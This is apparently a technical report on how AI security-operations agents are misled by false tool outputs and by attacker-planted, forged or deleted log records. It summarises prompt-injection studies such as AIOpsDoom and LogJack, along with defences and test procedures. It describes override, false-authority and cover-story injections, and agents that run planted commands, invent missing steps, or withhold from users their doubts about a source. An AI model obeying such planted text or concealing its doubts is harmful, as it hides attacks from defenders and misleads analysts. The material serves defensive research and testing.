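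Whether a model checks a source can depend on what the source reports. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied models that look for security flaws in C and C++ code with the help of a static analyser, a scanner that examines code without running it. They used pairs of functions, one vulnerable and the other repaired, and gave the models notes from the scanner. Some notes were true, while others were false assurances that a missing safety check existed or false alarms that an existing check was missing. A typical false assurance was that line 12 tested whether a number was negative, when it did not. The models had the code and could have refuted every false note by reading it.

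DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75% of 83 vulnerable functions when the notes were true and 64% when they contained false assurances. False alarms instead raised its accuracy on 67 repaired functions, from 67% with true notes to 79%, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

To compare models that differ in how often they flag code, Liu and Gao measured how far false notes moved verdicts towards their own claim:

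- assurance shift = share of "safe" verdicts with false assurances − share with true notes (on vulnerable functions);
- alarm shift = share of "vulnerable" verdicts with false alarms − share with true notes (on repaired functions);
- asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift.

The asymmetry would be zero for a model that deferred equally to both kinds of false note. Across seven further models from 2026, the average assurance shift was +11 percentage points and the average alarm shift was −6, with an asymmetry of 16 points after rounding (95% interval 10 to 24). The asymmetry was positive for all of the seven except Kimi K2.6, which flagged nearly every function regardless of the notes. False assurances lowered detection by 19 points in two of the seven, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. All the models came from four Chinese vendors, and the seven further ones ran with reasoning switched off, so the size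 of the effect may differ for the models a given SOC uses.

The models could usually have caught the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat only to check each claim against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. During an ordinary audit, it disputed at least one note in 80% of its answers to false alarms but only 28% of its answers to false assurances. A model has more reason to keep searching when a note says something is missing than when it says everything is in order.

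This asymmetry is likely to matter in triage, where wrongly accepting a "safe" report means dismissing an attack. Such a report could be an allow-list entry, a clean file scan or a note that an address belongs to the company's own scanner. These are harder to check in a SOC than in a code audit, because the agent has to search for contrary evidence instead of reading it next to the claim.

Liu and Gao tried to fix this by rewording assurances as claims to verify, which raised accuracy on the vulnerable functions from 64% to 82%. On new code the gain shrank to 7 points and was no longer statistically significant, which shows the risk of testing a remedy on too few cases. They also tried printing the contradicting line of code beside the note, but this didn't help.

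A separate checking step worked better. One call to the model checked each note against the code, and the audit then received the confirmed notes and a list of those the code contradicted. In a test on 300 unseen pairs, with the hypothesis fixed in advance, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%, without lowering it when the notes were true. Alibaba's qwen-plus gained 6 points, which could have been chance. In development, removing the refuted notes had helped less than showing them as refuted. A SOC could try having a separate step verify every "known good" claim before the agent gives its verdict.

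### Recency and stated reliability

Carletti and colleagues, whose finding about the order of evidence is in the previous section, also compared two cues models might use to choose between sources. They invented a risk score that rose or fell minute by minute. Each model received a list of readings and a written summary that pointed to opposite conclusions, then predicted whether the next score would be high or low. Seven open models from 2024 and 2025 handled 2,000 cases in each setting.

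In one setting, the two sources covered different periods, and the later one was correct. In another, they covered the same period, but either half the readings were missing or a note said the summary came from partially corrupted data. The models followed the more recent source fairly consistently, but they followed the source without stated defects much less consistently.

Preferring recent records is mostly a good habit for an agent that reads logs. But the recent source was always right in this experiment, so the results can't show whether the models would follow a new record that was wrong. The reliability setting was also harder than it sounds, because a series with half its readings missing can still show a clear trend, and a sensible reader might give it some weight.

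The models did worst when the second source was a forecast from an external tool. The prompt stated that the tool had analysed the same observations the model could see, so the forecast added no new evidence. Yet when the observations came first and the forecast second, Qwen3 and Gemma models in many cases followed the false forecast almost every time. Llama and Mistral were much less affected. A SIEM's severity score resembles such a forecast, because the SIEM calculates it from records the agent can often read directly. The models are small and the data is artificial, so the results may not hold for current models, but they are a reason to test how an agent uses severity scores.

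### A source-reliance test

A tester can find out which sources an agent depends on by changing one source's report at a time and seeing whether the agent's verdict changes. The tester then has to compare that dependence with how accurate the source is, because the agent may be right to rely heavily on an excellent source.

1. **Measure each source's record.** On old cases with a reliable answer key, count how often the source reports an attack as safe and how often it reports harmless activity as malicious. Keep the two rates separate.
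2. **Choose suitable cases.** Use alerts that the source reported correctly and that the agent judges correctly in repeated clean runs. The other available evidence should be enough to reach the verdict without that source. Otherwise a changed verdict may be perfectly sensible.
3. **Alter one report.** Change "malicious" to a false "safe" on the attacks, and "safe" to a false "malicious" on the harmless alerts. Leave everything else alone.
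4. **Record the new verdict.** Count changes to dismissal, to escalation and to abstention separately, and compare them with the number of verdicts that change between two clean runs.
5. **Compare influence with accuracy.** A source that often errs in one direction should rarely decide a verdict in that direction.

The answer key in the first step must not depend on the source being measured. If a SOC had dismissed the 3CX alerts in the week after 22 March 2023 because VirusTotal found nothing, and had then scored its tools against its own verdicts from that week, it would have counted SentinelOne as wrong and VirusTotal as right.

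The altered report should also reach the agent through the tool that normally delivers it. Yang and colleagues found that six models adopted false calculations 40.2% of the time when the code tool returned them, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same numbers. The two set-ups differed in other ways, including whether the model had access to the tool. Still, a tester who pastes a false report into the prompt could greatly underestimate how much the agent would trust the same report from its tool.

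Changing one source at a time can miss an agent's excess trust in two sources that share data. If two reputation products draw on the same list, altering either one may not change the agent's verdict because the other still supports it. Sources with a common data supplier therefore also need a test in which both are wrong at once.

The 3CX attack makes a good test case. The agent receives an alert about unusual behaviour by a signed program from a well-known supplier, along with a clean file scan and forum posts calling the alert a false alarm. The tester then removes each reassuring source in turn to see which one, if any, was keeping the agent from escalating. The tester needs to change the program, supplier and file names, since a current model's training data probably includes accounts of the 3CX attack.

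### Missing, delayed and stale sources

A source can mislead an agent without containing anything false. For example, a log collector may stop, records may arrive late, or an inventory may describe the network as it was last month. Testers need a separate version of the test cases for each of these conditions.

| Condition | How to create it | Sound response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, with notice | The search returns an error stating that the source is unavailable | Use another source, or abstain if none will do |
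| Missing, without notice | The search returns no records, although the activity took place | Check that the source was recording at the time |
| Delayed | The record becomes available only after the first search | Search again before dismissing, or reopen the alert |
| Stale, with a date | The source returns an old copy that was correct when made | Confirm that the information is still true |
| Stale, without a date | The same copy, with the date removed | Find out its age, or give it little weight |

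The silent gap is probably the most dangerous, because the agents in ALERT-BENCH often dismissed attacks after empty searches. Comparing it with the announced gap shows whether the agent can distinguish a lack of activity from a lack of recording. An agent that escalates after an error but dismisses the alert after an empty result doesn't make that distinction unaided. The simplest remedy may be to have the search tool report when each source last received data.

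Staleness is easiest to test with facts about the local network. Suppose an inventory lists an address as the company's vulnerability scanner, but the IT department reassigned that address to a laptop last week. If malware on the laptop starts probing other machines, an agent that trusts the inventory will dismiss the alert as a routine scan. In the paired version, the inventory is up to date and everything else is identical.

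Carletti and colleagues' experiment left out the case where the newest record is wrong, so the tester should add it. In half the test cases, the old record should be outdated and the new one correct; in the other half, the old record should be correct and the new one should come from a faulty sensor. An agent that always follows the latest timestamp will do well on the first half and badly on the second.

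A test of how an agent handles delayed data has to continue after the agent's first verdict. If the agent dismisses an alert at 10:00 and the decisive login record arrives at 10:20, the dismissal may have been reasonable on the evidence available. Testers then need to check whether anything causes the agent to look at the alert again.

### An invented example with three sources

The numbers in this example are invented. A SOC's agent uses endpoint software, a network sensor and a reputation feed. The tester takes 100 attack alerts that all three sources reported as malicious and that the agent consistently escalated. The tester then changes one source's report to "safe".

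| Source | Attacks it wrongly reports as safe in normal use | Attacks the agent dismissed after a false "safe" report | Estimated share of all attacks lost this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint software | 5% | 12 of 100 | 0.6% |
| Network sensor | 15% | 8 of 100 | 1.2% |
| Reputation feed | 30% | 40 of 100 | 12.0% |

The last column multiplies how often the source is wrong by how often the agent follows it when it is wrong. The reputation feed is the least accurate source on attacks, yet it influences the agent most, and its errors would make the SOC miss about one attack in eight. With 100 cases, the feed's true rate of causing dismissals could be from about 31% to 50%, well above the 7% to 20% range for the endpoint software.

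The tester also changes reports to "malicious" on 100 harmless alerts. The agent escalates 10 of them after a false report from the feed and 30 after one from the endpoint software. Pooling the results from both directions would hide the problem. False reports from the feed change 50 of 200 verdicts and those from the endpoint software change 42, so the two sources would appear to have similar influence.

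Suppose the SOC forbids the agent from dismissing an alert based on the feed alone and repeats the test. If a false "safe" report then leads to 10 dismissals instead of 40, the estimated share of attacks missed this way falls from 12% to 3%. The SOC would also have to check how many more harmless alerts the agent escalates.

The multiplication assumes that the feed's real errors affect the agent the same way the planted ones do, and that the other two sources are right when the feed is wrong. If the endpoint software tends to miss the same attacks as the feed, the real loss will be larger.

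### Why written reasons don't settle the question

Running hundreds of altered cases takes much more work than reading the agent's explanations, but it shows what the verdict would have been without a particular source. An explanation only lists evidence that fits the verdict. Two agents might both write that they dismissed an alert because of a valid signature, a clean scan and normal network traffic, even though the first would have escalated if the scan had found anything and the second would have dismissed the alert on the signature alone.

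*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, draws the same distinction between evidence that supports a conclusion and events that influenced it. A tool's output can affect a decision without justifying it. Even a complete search log shows which records the agent retrieved but not how much each one affected its decision.

Yang and colleagues read the full reasoning of two Qwen3 models in cases where the models had adopted a false calculation. The models noted a conflict in 88% to 96% of these cases and wrote down the correct value in 64% to 73%, but still answered with the false one. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted a false result warned the user about it. An analyst who saw only the final answer would usually not have known that the model had doubted its source.

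This is harder to study in some commercial models, which show only a summary of their reasoning. Even the full reasoning can be misleading, as Kawada and Kellis's results in the previous section suggest.

The agent's explanations can still help a tester decide where to begin. If the agent cites the reputation feed in most of its dismissals, that feed is a sensible source to alter first. Sources the agent never cites need testing too, because a severity score at the top of every alert, for example, could influence every verdict without appearing in the explanations.

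## Can an attacker change the agent's verdict by tampering with logs?

An attacker can change a verdict through the logs, and the easiest way requires no access to the defender's systems. Anyone who sends a request to a website chooses the web address in it and the user agent, a line of text in which a browser gives its name and version. Anyone who tries to log in chooses the username that is recorded if the attempt fails. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that a provider should record these strings faithfully, but that doing so passes an attacker's words to every program that reads the log. If one of those programs is a language model, it receives both the evidence and its instructions as text, so it may treat the attacker's words as instructions.

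An attacker may be able to write a lot of text into an agent's logs. The security company Eye Security reports in *Log poisoning in AI agents* (Kerkhofs, 2026) that OpenClaw, an AI assistant that can act on its user's machines, copied two parts of each web request into its logs unfiltered. An outsider could insert nearly 15 KB of text this way, or roughly 2,500 words.

### Planting, forging and deleting

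| Tampering | What the attacker does | Access it usually needs |
|---|---|---|
| Planting text | Puts misleading words in a field of a genuine record | None for web addresses or usernames; a foothold inside for command lines |
| Forging events | Creates records of things that never happened | Control of a machine, account or sensor that sends logs |
| Deleting or stopping records | Erases records or switches off recording | Administrator rights on the machine or the logging system |

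Planted text leaves the real evidence in place, so a careful reader can still reach the right verdict. That may be impossible if the attacker forges or deletes records. The boundaries between these attacks depend partly on the software. If a logging program doesn't neutralise line breaks, an outsider may be able to end one record and begin another, and so forge an event without any access. Wiping a machine's own logs doesn't remove copies that the SIEM has already received.

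### Four kinds of planted text

The fullest published test of planted text in security logs is by Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. Their attacker has no credentials and knows that a language model will read the logs, but doesn't know its instructions. They generated artificial logs of attacks such as password guessing and SQL injection (sending database commands through a web form), and appended text to one randomly chosen field of each. The text was of four kinds:

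- **Direct override:** an order to disregard earlier instructions and call the entry harmless.
- **Persona hijack:** a false claim that someone in authority, such as a SOC administrator, has approved the entry.
- **Context manipulation:** an imitation of the format around the log, such as a marker that the log has ended, followed by a forged verdict.
- **Obfuscated payload:** an override dressed up to look like encoded data. The words themselves stayed readable, so this didn't test real encoding.

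OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, from July 2024, read each log and had to classify it, summarise it, or recommend a response. It had no search tools here, so it worked as an analyst's assistant, not a full security agent. Much stronger models have since appeared.

Each task ran under four set-ups. In the first, which was undefended, the model received the log's fields as plain text. In the second, tags surrounded each field and the model was told that the contents were untrusted data. The third added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases. The fourth kept the tags, dropped the filter, and limited the output to fixed labels or pre-written sentences. Each of the 48 combinations of text, task and set-up used 120 attack logs and 80 harmless ones.

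The table gives the share of attack logs on which the planted text succeeded. For classification, this is the follow rate.

| Task and planted text | Undefended | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and fixed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification, imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
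| Summary, imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation, imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average over all four kinds of text | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

Direct overrides never changed a classification, with or without defences, but they corrupted up to 15% of summaries. Text that imitated encoding failed in all 12 of its conditions. This result serves as a rough control and suggests that GPT-4o-mini reliably identified these attacks unless something misled it.

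The averages in the last row understate the risk because they include two kinds of text that rarely or never worked. For false authority and imitated structure alone, the average success rate fell from about 50% without defences to about 24% with fixed outputs. An attacker who picked the more effective of the two for each task would still have succeeded on 33% of classifications, 38% of summaries and 20% of recommendations.

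Adding a defence did not always help. False claims of authority hid 15% of attacks from a classifier with tags, but 33% when its output was also restricted to a set of permitted labels. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that restricting the choice gives the false claims more influence over the decision, although "suspicious" was one of the permitted labels. Restricting the output does not stop the model from reading the planted text. A phrase filter acts before the model reads it, but catches only the phrasing its designer expected.

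The margin of error for a single condition is 7 to 9 percentage points, so the results for the filter and the fixed outputs are too close to rank. The published results also omit the false-alarm rate on the 80 harmless logs, so a defence that made the model label more logs malicious, including harmless ones, would look good in this table.

### Why summaries are easier to corrupt

A classifier answers one question about the log, while a model writing a summary also chooses which facts to include and how strongly to state them. Planted text can influence each of those choices, so the summary can omit an attack or describe it as an ordinary request that needs no action. When imitated structure corrupted 96% of undefended summaries, none had an explicit "benign" label, so a monitor that looked only for such labels would have missed all the corrupted summaries.

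The zero evidently covers only formal labels, because the one corrupted summary that Pandey and Bhujang print says in passing that the entry "has been classified as benign", although the original log contained an obvious SQL injection.

Some of the gap between summaries and classifications comes from the scoring. A classification counts as a success for the attacker only if the model labels the attack benign, while a summary counts if it omits the attack, accepts the planted instruction or ends with a false reassurance. The broader criterion is reasonable, because an analyst who reads such a summary may well close the alert, but it means the 96% and 17% figures don't measure the same thing.

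Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* also tested summaries and found a much lower rate. It planted text in a network log that an AI summariser would retrieve, and the attack succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%) across five open models and nine conditions. Even at that rate, planted text poses a greater risk to a SOC whose analysts work mainly from summaries than its agent's classification score suggests.

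### A simulated analyst that predicted badly

Calling a commercial model thousands of times costs money, so Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst, a program whose responses they based on earlier research into prompt injection. It always gives the same result for the same case, which makes it useful for checking that test software works. However, it was a poor predictor of GPT-4o-mini's behavior. It predicted that direct overrides would hide 92% of attacks from an undefended classifier, when in fact they hid none.

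| Task | Correlation with the real model | Simulator's average error | Average error if one predicts that planted text never works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.22 | 30 points | 13 points |
| Summary | 0.42 | 27 points | 26 points |
| Recommendation | 0.47 | 22 points | 13 points |

The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows that the simulator did worse than a constant guess of zero on all three tasks. Its main fault was that it was based on older research, in which blunt commands to ignore instructions were among the strongest attacks. Developers have since trained models to resist them. The simulator predicted 95% for undefended summaries, close to the actual 96%, but underestimated how well imitated structure would work against the defences. A SOC that tests its agent against a scripted stand-in, or against a list of well-known injection phrases, may therefore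 focus on the attacks least likely to work.

### Newer models and believable stories

Canale's experiments from November 2026 suggest the same about current models. Fixed instruction-like phrases in attacker-written fields made Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small Google model, close one case that it would otherwise have kept open, but had no such effect on Gemini 4.

Canale then had another model play an attacker who learns from failure. The model wrote text for fields that an intruder legitimately controls, such as a program's location, its command line or the stated reason for an access request. It received only the verdict, and tried again if the alert stayed open. Excluding cases that the models closed without any planted text, flash-lite closed 22% after one attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 17% after one attempt and still 17% after four, but that is only about 4 of 24 cases.

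The successful texts used cover stories instead of orders: an urgent repair that another team had approved, a routine health check, a ticket number. Telling a model to treat every field as data doesn't defend against this, because the model can still rely on false data. The agent has to check the story against a record that the attacker can't write to, such as the ticketing system.

The attacker succeeded less often when the model could close an alert only with high confidence and a risk score below a set limit. The success rate fell from 17% to 8% against Gemini 4 and from 56% to 30% against flash-lite. In Canale's complete system, the attacker hid none of the seven attacks it targeted, but with so few attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 35%.

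Models differ so much that a result for one is weak evidence about another. *LogJack* (2026) tests agents that may run commands they find in cloud logs. Planted text hijacked Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) in 86% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) in none of 160.

### Forged events

*HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a forgery against an agent that reconstructs the chain of events behind an alert. GPT-4o (from May 2024) proposes links between events, and an ordinary program treats a link as verified only if it matches identifiers in the surviving logs, such as a pair of network addresses. The attacker knows this and adds false network records that match links that never existed. These additions equal 5% of a day's network records.

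Precision, the share of reconstructed links that were real, fell from 90.4% to 81.7%. The share of chains with at least one physically impossible step, such as a program running before anything had written it to disk, rose from 7.0% to 14.6%. Recall hardly changed, so the forgeries added false links without hiding many real ones. A checking program's reliability depends on the records it checks against, much as Zhang's conflict-aware system depended on its reference examples.

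### Deleted records

Real intruders are known to delete log entries selectively. *APTInvestBench*, by Wang and colleagues, cites a joint government advisory that documents this in confirmed intrusions by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group. An agent that finds the resulting gap might report it, dismiss the alert because nothing looks wrong, or invent something to fill it.

Zhao and colleagues measured how often agents invent steps when log records are missing. They removed 30% of the records from a public collection of Windows logs and gave an ordinary GPT-4o agent search tools equivalent to those of their own system, HunterAgent. Of the chains of events the GPT-4o agent reconstructed, 62.3% contained an impossible step, compared with 7.0% for HunterAgent.

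HunterAgent does better because it keeps a running penalty score. Each link without surviving evidence raises the score, and raises it more if the link is unlike known attacks or its timing is odd. When the score passes a limit calibrated on harmless activity, HunterAgent stops searching and reports insufficient evidence.

| Records removed | Share of real links recovered | Share of reported links that were real | Investigations that stopped for lack of evidence |
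|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.4% | 93.1% | 2.9% |
| 30% | 81.5% | 90.4% | 15.3% |
| 50% | 59.8% | 87.2% | 70.1% |
| 70% | 27.3% | 84.0% | 95.7% |

When most of the evidence was gone, HunterAgent found little, but most of what it reported was still true. This restraint comes from a fixed rule rather than the model's judgement, so another SOC could copy it. The rule also requires at least one relevant source that the attacker hasn't touched.

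Zhao and colleagues modelled their deletions on real intruders' methods, such as wiping event logs in bulk. Wang and colleagues targeted only one step in an attack, removing records until no combination of those left could prove it had happened. As a control, they removed the same number of harmless records of the same type from about the same time. Without such a control, a tester can't tell whether an agent did worse because the proof was gone or because the log had fewer records.

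They then reviewed 56 reports by agents running MiniMax-M3. The chosen action was missing from 21 of 28 reports after the targeted deletion and 18 of 28 after the harmless one. Because the agents usually overlooked the action even when the records proving it remained, its omission after a targeted deletion can't be taken as caution. Of the 17 reports that did mention the action, five included a specific detail that the cited records didn't support.

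The deletion had no consistent effect on the rest of the investigation. GPT-6 Astra, from 2026, cited sufficient evidence for 53.1% of the other provable actions in both versions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 19 points higher after the targeted deletion, probably because of variation between runs.

Two agents handled missing logs differently. An agent running MiniMax-M3 lost access to the web server's logs and kept querying them. It never found the intact endpoint records that identified the program behind a malicious file. GPT-5.6 Sol, another 2026 model, investigated a different intrusion without any endpoint logs. Its searches for two of the three starting alerts found nothing, but it built its report from the network traffic and listed what it couldn't prove as hypotheses. The instructions for this benchmark may have helped, because they warn agents that an empty search doesn't make an alert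 false.

None of these experiments required agents to decide whether to dismiss or escalate an alert. In ALERT-BENCH, Tsegai and colleagues found that four of five designs dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when their searches returned nothing. The logs there were complete and the agents had searched badly, so the study did not test whether an attacker could cause the same dismissals by deleting records. That inference is plausible, though, because the agent sees an empty result either way.

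### A test for planted text

1. **List every field the agent reads and who can write it.** Separate fields open to any outsider from those that require a login or a foothold. Include email subjects, DNS names, file names and access justifications as well as web addresses, usernames and user agents.
2. **Send the text through the real entrance.** In an isolated copy of the system, submit the request or failed login and let the normal software record it. Logging software may cut, escape or rearrange the text, and a tester who pastes it into the prompt would miss this.
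3. **Cover each kind of text in each field.** Use direct overrides, false authority, imitated structure, disguised text and cover stories. Write new examples for the final test, since a developer may have tuned the filter to the old ones.
4. **Test every kind of output.** Score the verdict, the summary and the recommended response separately, and check whether the text changed the agent's searches. A summary passes only if it states the attack and its seriousness correctly.
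5. **Let the attacker retry.** Allow a fixed number of attempts with feedback on the verdict, and report success after the first attempt and after the last. Real attackers seldom see verdicts, but they may notice that nobody has blocked them.

Each attack alert with planted text needs two comparison versions, one without the planted text and one with ordinary text of the same length in the same field. Harmless alerts need the planted text too, so the SOC can tell whether the defence escalates everything that looks odd. Some harmless alerts should contain genuine maintenance notes or real ticket numbers, because an agent that distrusts all of them would resist every cover story but save no work.

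The number of cases per field matters because an attack that fails in all 60 independent attempts could still have a success rate of about 5%. Testers should count whole intrusions as well as alerts. If planted text has a 68% chance of hiding each alert and an intrusion raises five alerts, the attacker hides all five only about 15% of the time, provided the outcomes are independent. They may not be, because text that works on one alert will often work on similar ones.

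### The deletion test

The deletion test starts with attack alerts that the agent reliably escalates when the logs are complete. Every version of the test keeps the alert and changes only the records that the agent could search for.

| Version | What the tester removes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nothing | The agent's normal miss rate |
| Harmless deletion | As many unrelated records, of the same type and time | The effect of a thinner log |
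| Silent deletion | Every combination of records that would prove the attack | Whether missing proof leads to dismissal |
| Visible deletion | The same records, leaving a sign such as a "log cleared" event or a machine that suddenly falls silent | Whether the agent notices the gap |

In an invented example with 100 attack alerts, the agent dismisses 4 with complete logs, 6 after the harmless deletion and 40 after the silent one. Losing the proof therefore accounts for about 34 dismissals (40 minus 6). If the agent still dismisses 38 when the deletion leaves a visible sign, it isn't using that sign. The SOC could then add a rule that blocks closing any alert while an expected log source has stopped sending logs.

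The tester should record separately whether the agent mentions missing records and what verdict it gives. An agent might note that records are missing and dismiss the alert anyway, or escalate it because of an event it has invented. If a deletion leaves no trace, the agent may be unable to tell that anything is missing, so it is fair to require only that it abstain or escalate when there isn't enough evidence to explain the alert.

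Some of the harmless alerts in the test should also have missing log records. *SherAgent* (2026) lists faulty filtering, failed collection and attackers' own efforts as reasons for missing records. If a collector breaks down for an hour, an agent that treats every gap as an attack will send that hour's alerts to analysts, so the results should also include the analysts' workload during an ordinary outage.

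## Can false telemetry lead an agent to a harmful action?

Planted text that changes an agent's verdict can hide an attack. If the agent is also allowed to install software, change settings or isolate machines, an attacker can try to make it do the damage. In one study, agents that repair IT systems proposed an outsider's harmful remedy in about nine out of ten runs. In another, agents ran a planted command word for word in 0% to 86% of runs, depending on the model. Neither study used SOC agents, and stronger models have since appeared.

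### False causes and planted commands

A false cause in the telemetry gives the agent a wrong answer to its assigned task, whereas a planted command directs it to do something else.

Suppose a website starts returning errors and an agent has to find out why. In a planted log entry, an attacker blames the errors on an incompatible component and recommends replacing it with a version the attacker can exploit. The agent was already looking for a cause and a repair, and the log appears to contain both. Replacing the component would be sensible if the explanation were true, so the agent reaches the attacker's remedy by its own reasoning while still trying to fix the website.

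The entry, like the cover stories in Canale's experiments, contains no order to ignore instructions, so a model trained to refuse such orders may still accept it. The agent has to notice that nothing else supports the explanation, or that repair advice doesn't belong in a field that normally holds a username.

### AIOpsDoom

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026), a USENIX Security paper, introduces AIOpsDoom, a tool for attacking agents used in AIOps, the use of AI to run IT systems. An AIOps agent receives an alert about a malfunction, searches the telemetry, names the cause, and recommends or carries out a repair. It looks for faults, whereas a SOC agent looks for intruders, but the two follow nearly the same steps. The team expects the attack to work in SOCs too, but did not test it there.

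The attacker has no access to the system and doesn't know which model the agent uses. AIOpsDoom maps the parts of a public website that accept input, then sends many faulty requests containing the false cause and the remedy. Software tends to record the input that caused an error, so some of this text ends up in the telemetry. The errors are real, and they also raise the alert that starts the agent.

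On a demonstration social network, an attacker sent 120 requests that left planted text in 29 records. An agent running GPT-4o checked network errors, dropped packets and memory use before it opened the web server's log, where it found the planted text. It then blamed an outdated web server and recommended upgrading it from a software source the attacker had chosen.

The full test combined three demonstration applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful remedies into 36 configurations. The team ran each configuration five times, for 180 trials. The models were GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and GPT-4.1 (April 2025 version).

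| What varied | Share of trials in which the agent proposed the attacker's remedy |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful remedy | Downgrade to a vulnerable version 93%, add a malicious software source 88%, weaken a security setting 88% |

The average was 90%. The paper's analysis of failures lists 20 failed runs, which would make it 89%.

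A trial counted as a success for the attacker if another language model judged that the agent's final answer matched the remedy the attacker intended. The team checked 20 of these judgements by hand and found no mistakes. The 90% is therefore the rate at which agents proposed a harmful repair. Fewer of these repairs would reach the system where a person has to approve them.

The attack's success depended heavily on the wording of the planted text. Pasquini and colleagues used the same delivery method to try ten conventional injections, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, against GPT-4o on the social network. None of them worked. The agent recognised the input as malicious in 54% of these runs and ignored it in 43%.

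The result is limited because the only errors in the applications were ones the attacker had caused. An agent investigating a real malfunction would find evidence of another cause, which might make the attack harder. However, the attack doesn't depend on an alert. When the team ran the Flash design with GPT-4.1 on a schedule and asked it to look for anomalies, the agent still proposed the attacker's remedy in 11 of 15 runs.

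### Why some attempts failed

Thirteen of the 20 failures were on the hotel application, where an outsider could influence only the records of requested web addresses. Web addresses encode spaces and punctuation as strings of symbols, which garbled the planted text so badly that agents often disregarded it. In the shop, most of the five failures occurred because the text never reached the agent, which had many other records to read.

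AIOpsDoom succeeded in 92% of the shop trials, even though it planted only about 5.5 records per 100 requests there, compared with 22 for the hotel and 75 for the social network.

Some agents recognised the attack. GPT-4.1 was more likely than GPT-4o to notice that an entry looked broken or contained advice that didn't belong there. The Flash design with GPT-4.1 still proposed the harmful remedy in 82% of its trials.

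### True details in a false diagnosis

Agents often added their own findings to the planted explanation. In the social network example, the attacker's text didn't give the web server's exact version, but the agent found the correct version and included it in its diagnosis.

The correct version number makes the report more convincing to a reviewer. An analyst who looks it up will find it correct and may take that as a sign of careful work. But it does not show that this version caused the errors. The analyst would also have to check whether the version is known to fail in this way and whether the errors began when someone installed it. A second language model reviewing the report could make the same mistake, particularly if it is given the report without the log entry.

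### The AIOpsShield defence

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, removes outsiders' text from telemetry before the agent reads it.

1. Before deployment, AIOpsShield sends faulty requests to the application it protects, with a unique harmless marker where an attacker would put text.
2. It searches the resulting telemetry for the marker, which shows which fields an outsider can write to.
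3. A language model drafts a template for each type of record and labels its fields. Fields that contained the marker count as untrusted.
4. In operation, AIOpsShield replaces every untrusted value with a placeholder such as "User#12".

The same value always gets the same placeholder, so an agent can see that one unknown user caused fifty failed logins without reading the name that user typed. People can still inspect the original logs.

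The set-up produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel and 132 for the shop. When the team repeated the attacks, none succeeded. To check whether the defence made agents less useful, the team also ran the Flash design with GPT-4.1 three times on each of twelve tasks, with no attack. It completed 18 of the 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 with it. This result is reassuring, but the test was not very sensitive, because the agent failed five of the twelve tasks every time, with or without the defence.

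The perfect result against attacks probably also overstates how well AIOpsShield would protect a deployed system. AIOpsShield finds untrusted fields with the same crawling and request-sending program that AIOpsDoom uses to attack them, so its templates were likely to cover the fields under attack. An attacker might get through by finding another entry point or by using a log message that a later software update had added. Pasquini and colleagues recommend that defenders add entry points from their own knowledge of the application and check the templates by hand.

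Placeholders would cause a more basic problem in a SOC, where the attacker's text is often the evidence. Repairing a web server rarely requires the name a stranger typed into a login form, but database commands in a web address reveal an SQL injection, and the subject line may identify a phishing email. A placeholder would hide both. One possible compromise is to have a conventional program examine the original text and pass the agent a fixed label, such as "contains database commands". Nobody tested that version, and it would fail wherever the labels left out something the agent needed.

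### Commands found in cloud logs

In April 2026, Harsh Shah tested eight models on *LogJack*, the benchmark for agents that can run commands while reading cloud logs. It has 32 attack payloads, each planted as text in a realistic log, error report or similar record. Some are crude, while others present the attacker's command as the documented fix for an error and cite an invented procedure number. These resemble the false cause but usually give the exact command. Ten more records contain realistic errors and no attack.

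Each model went through 160 trials, five for each payload. The test software recorded the agent's commands without running them and ended the trial at the first dangerous one. In the main condition, the agent's instructions described it as a debugging assistant that investigates and fixes problems. Another condition added an instruction to report its findings and not execute any fixes.

| Model | Ran the planted command word for word | Ran any dangerous command | Noticed the attack | Ran any dangerous command on harmless records | Ran the planted command when told not to execute fixes |
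|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% | 0% |

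Comparing the attack trials with the harmless records changes the interpretation of some results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, but it ran some other dangerous command in 31 of 160 attack trials and in none of 50 harmless ones. The planted text evidently influenced it, so its score of zero for verbatim execution overstates its safety. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless records as on attacks, so a general readiness to make changes may explain some of them. Llama ran dangerous commands on 44% of the harmless records, so it would be risky even without an attacker.

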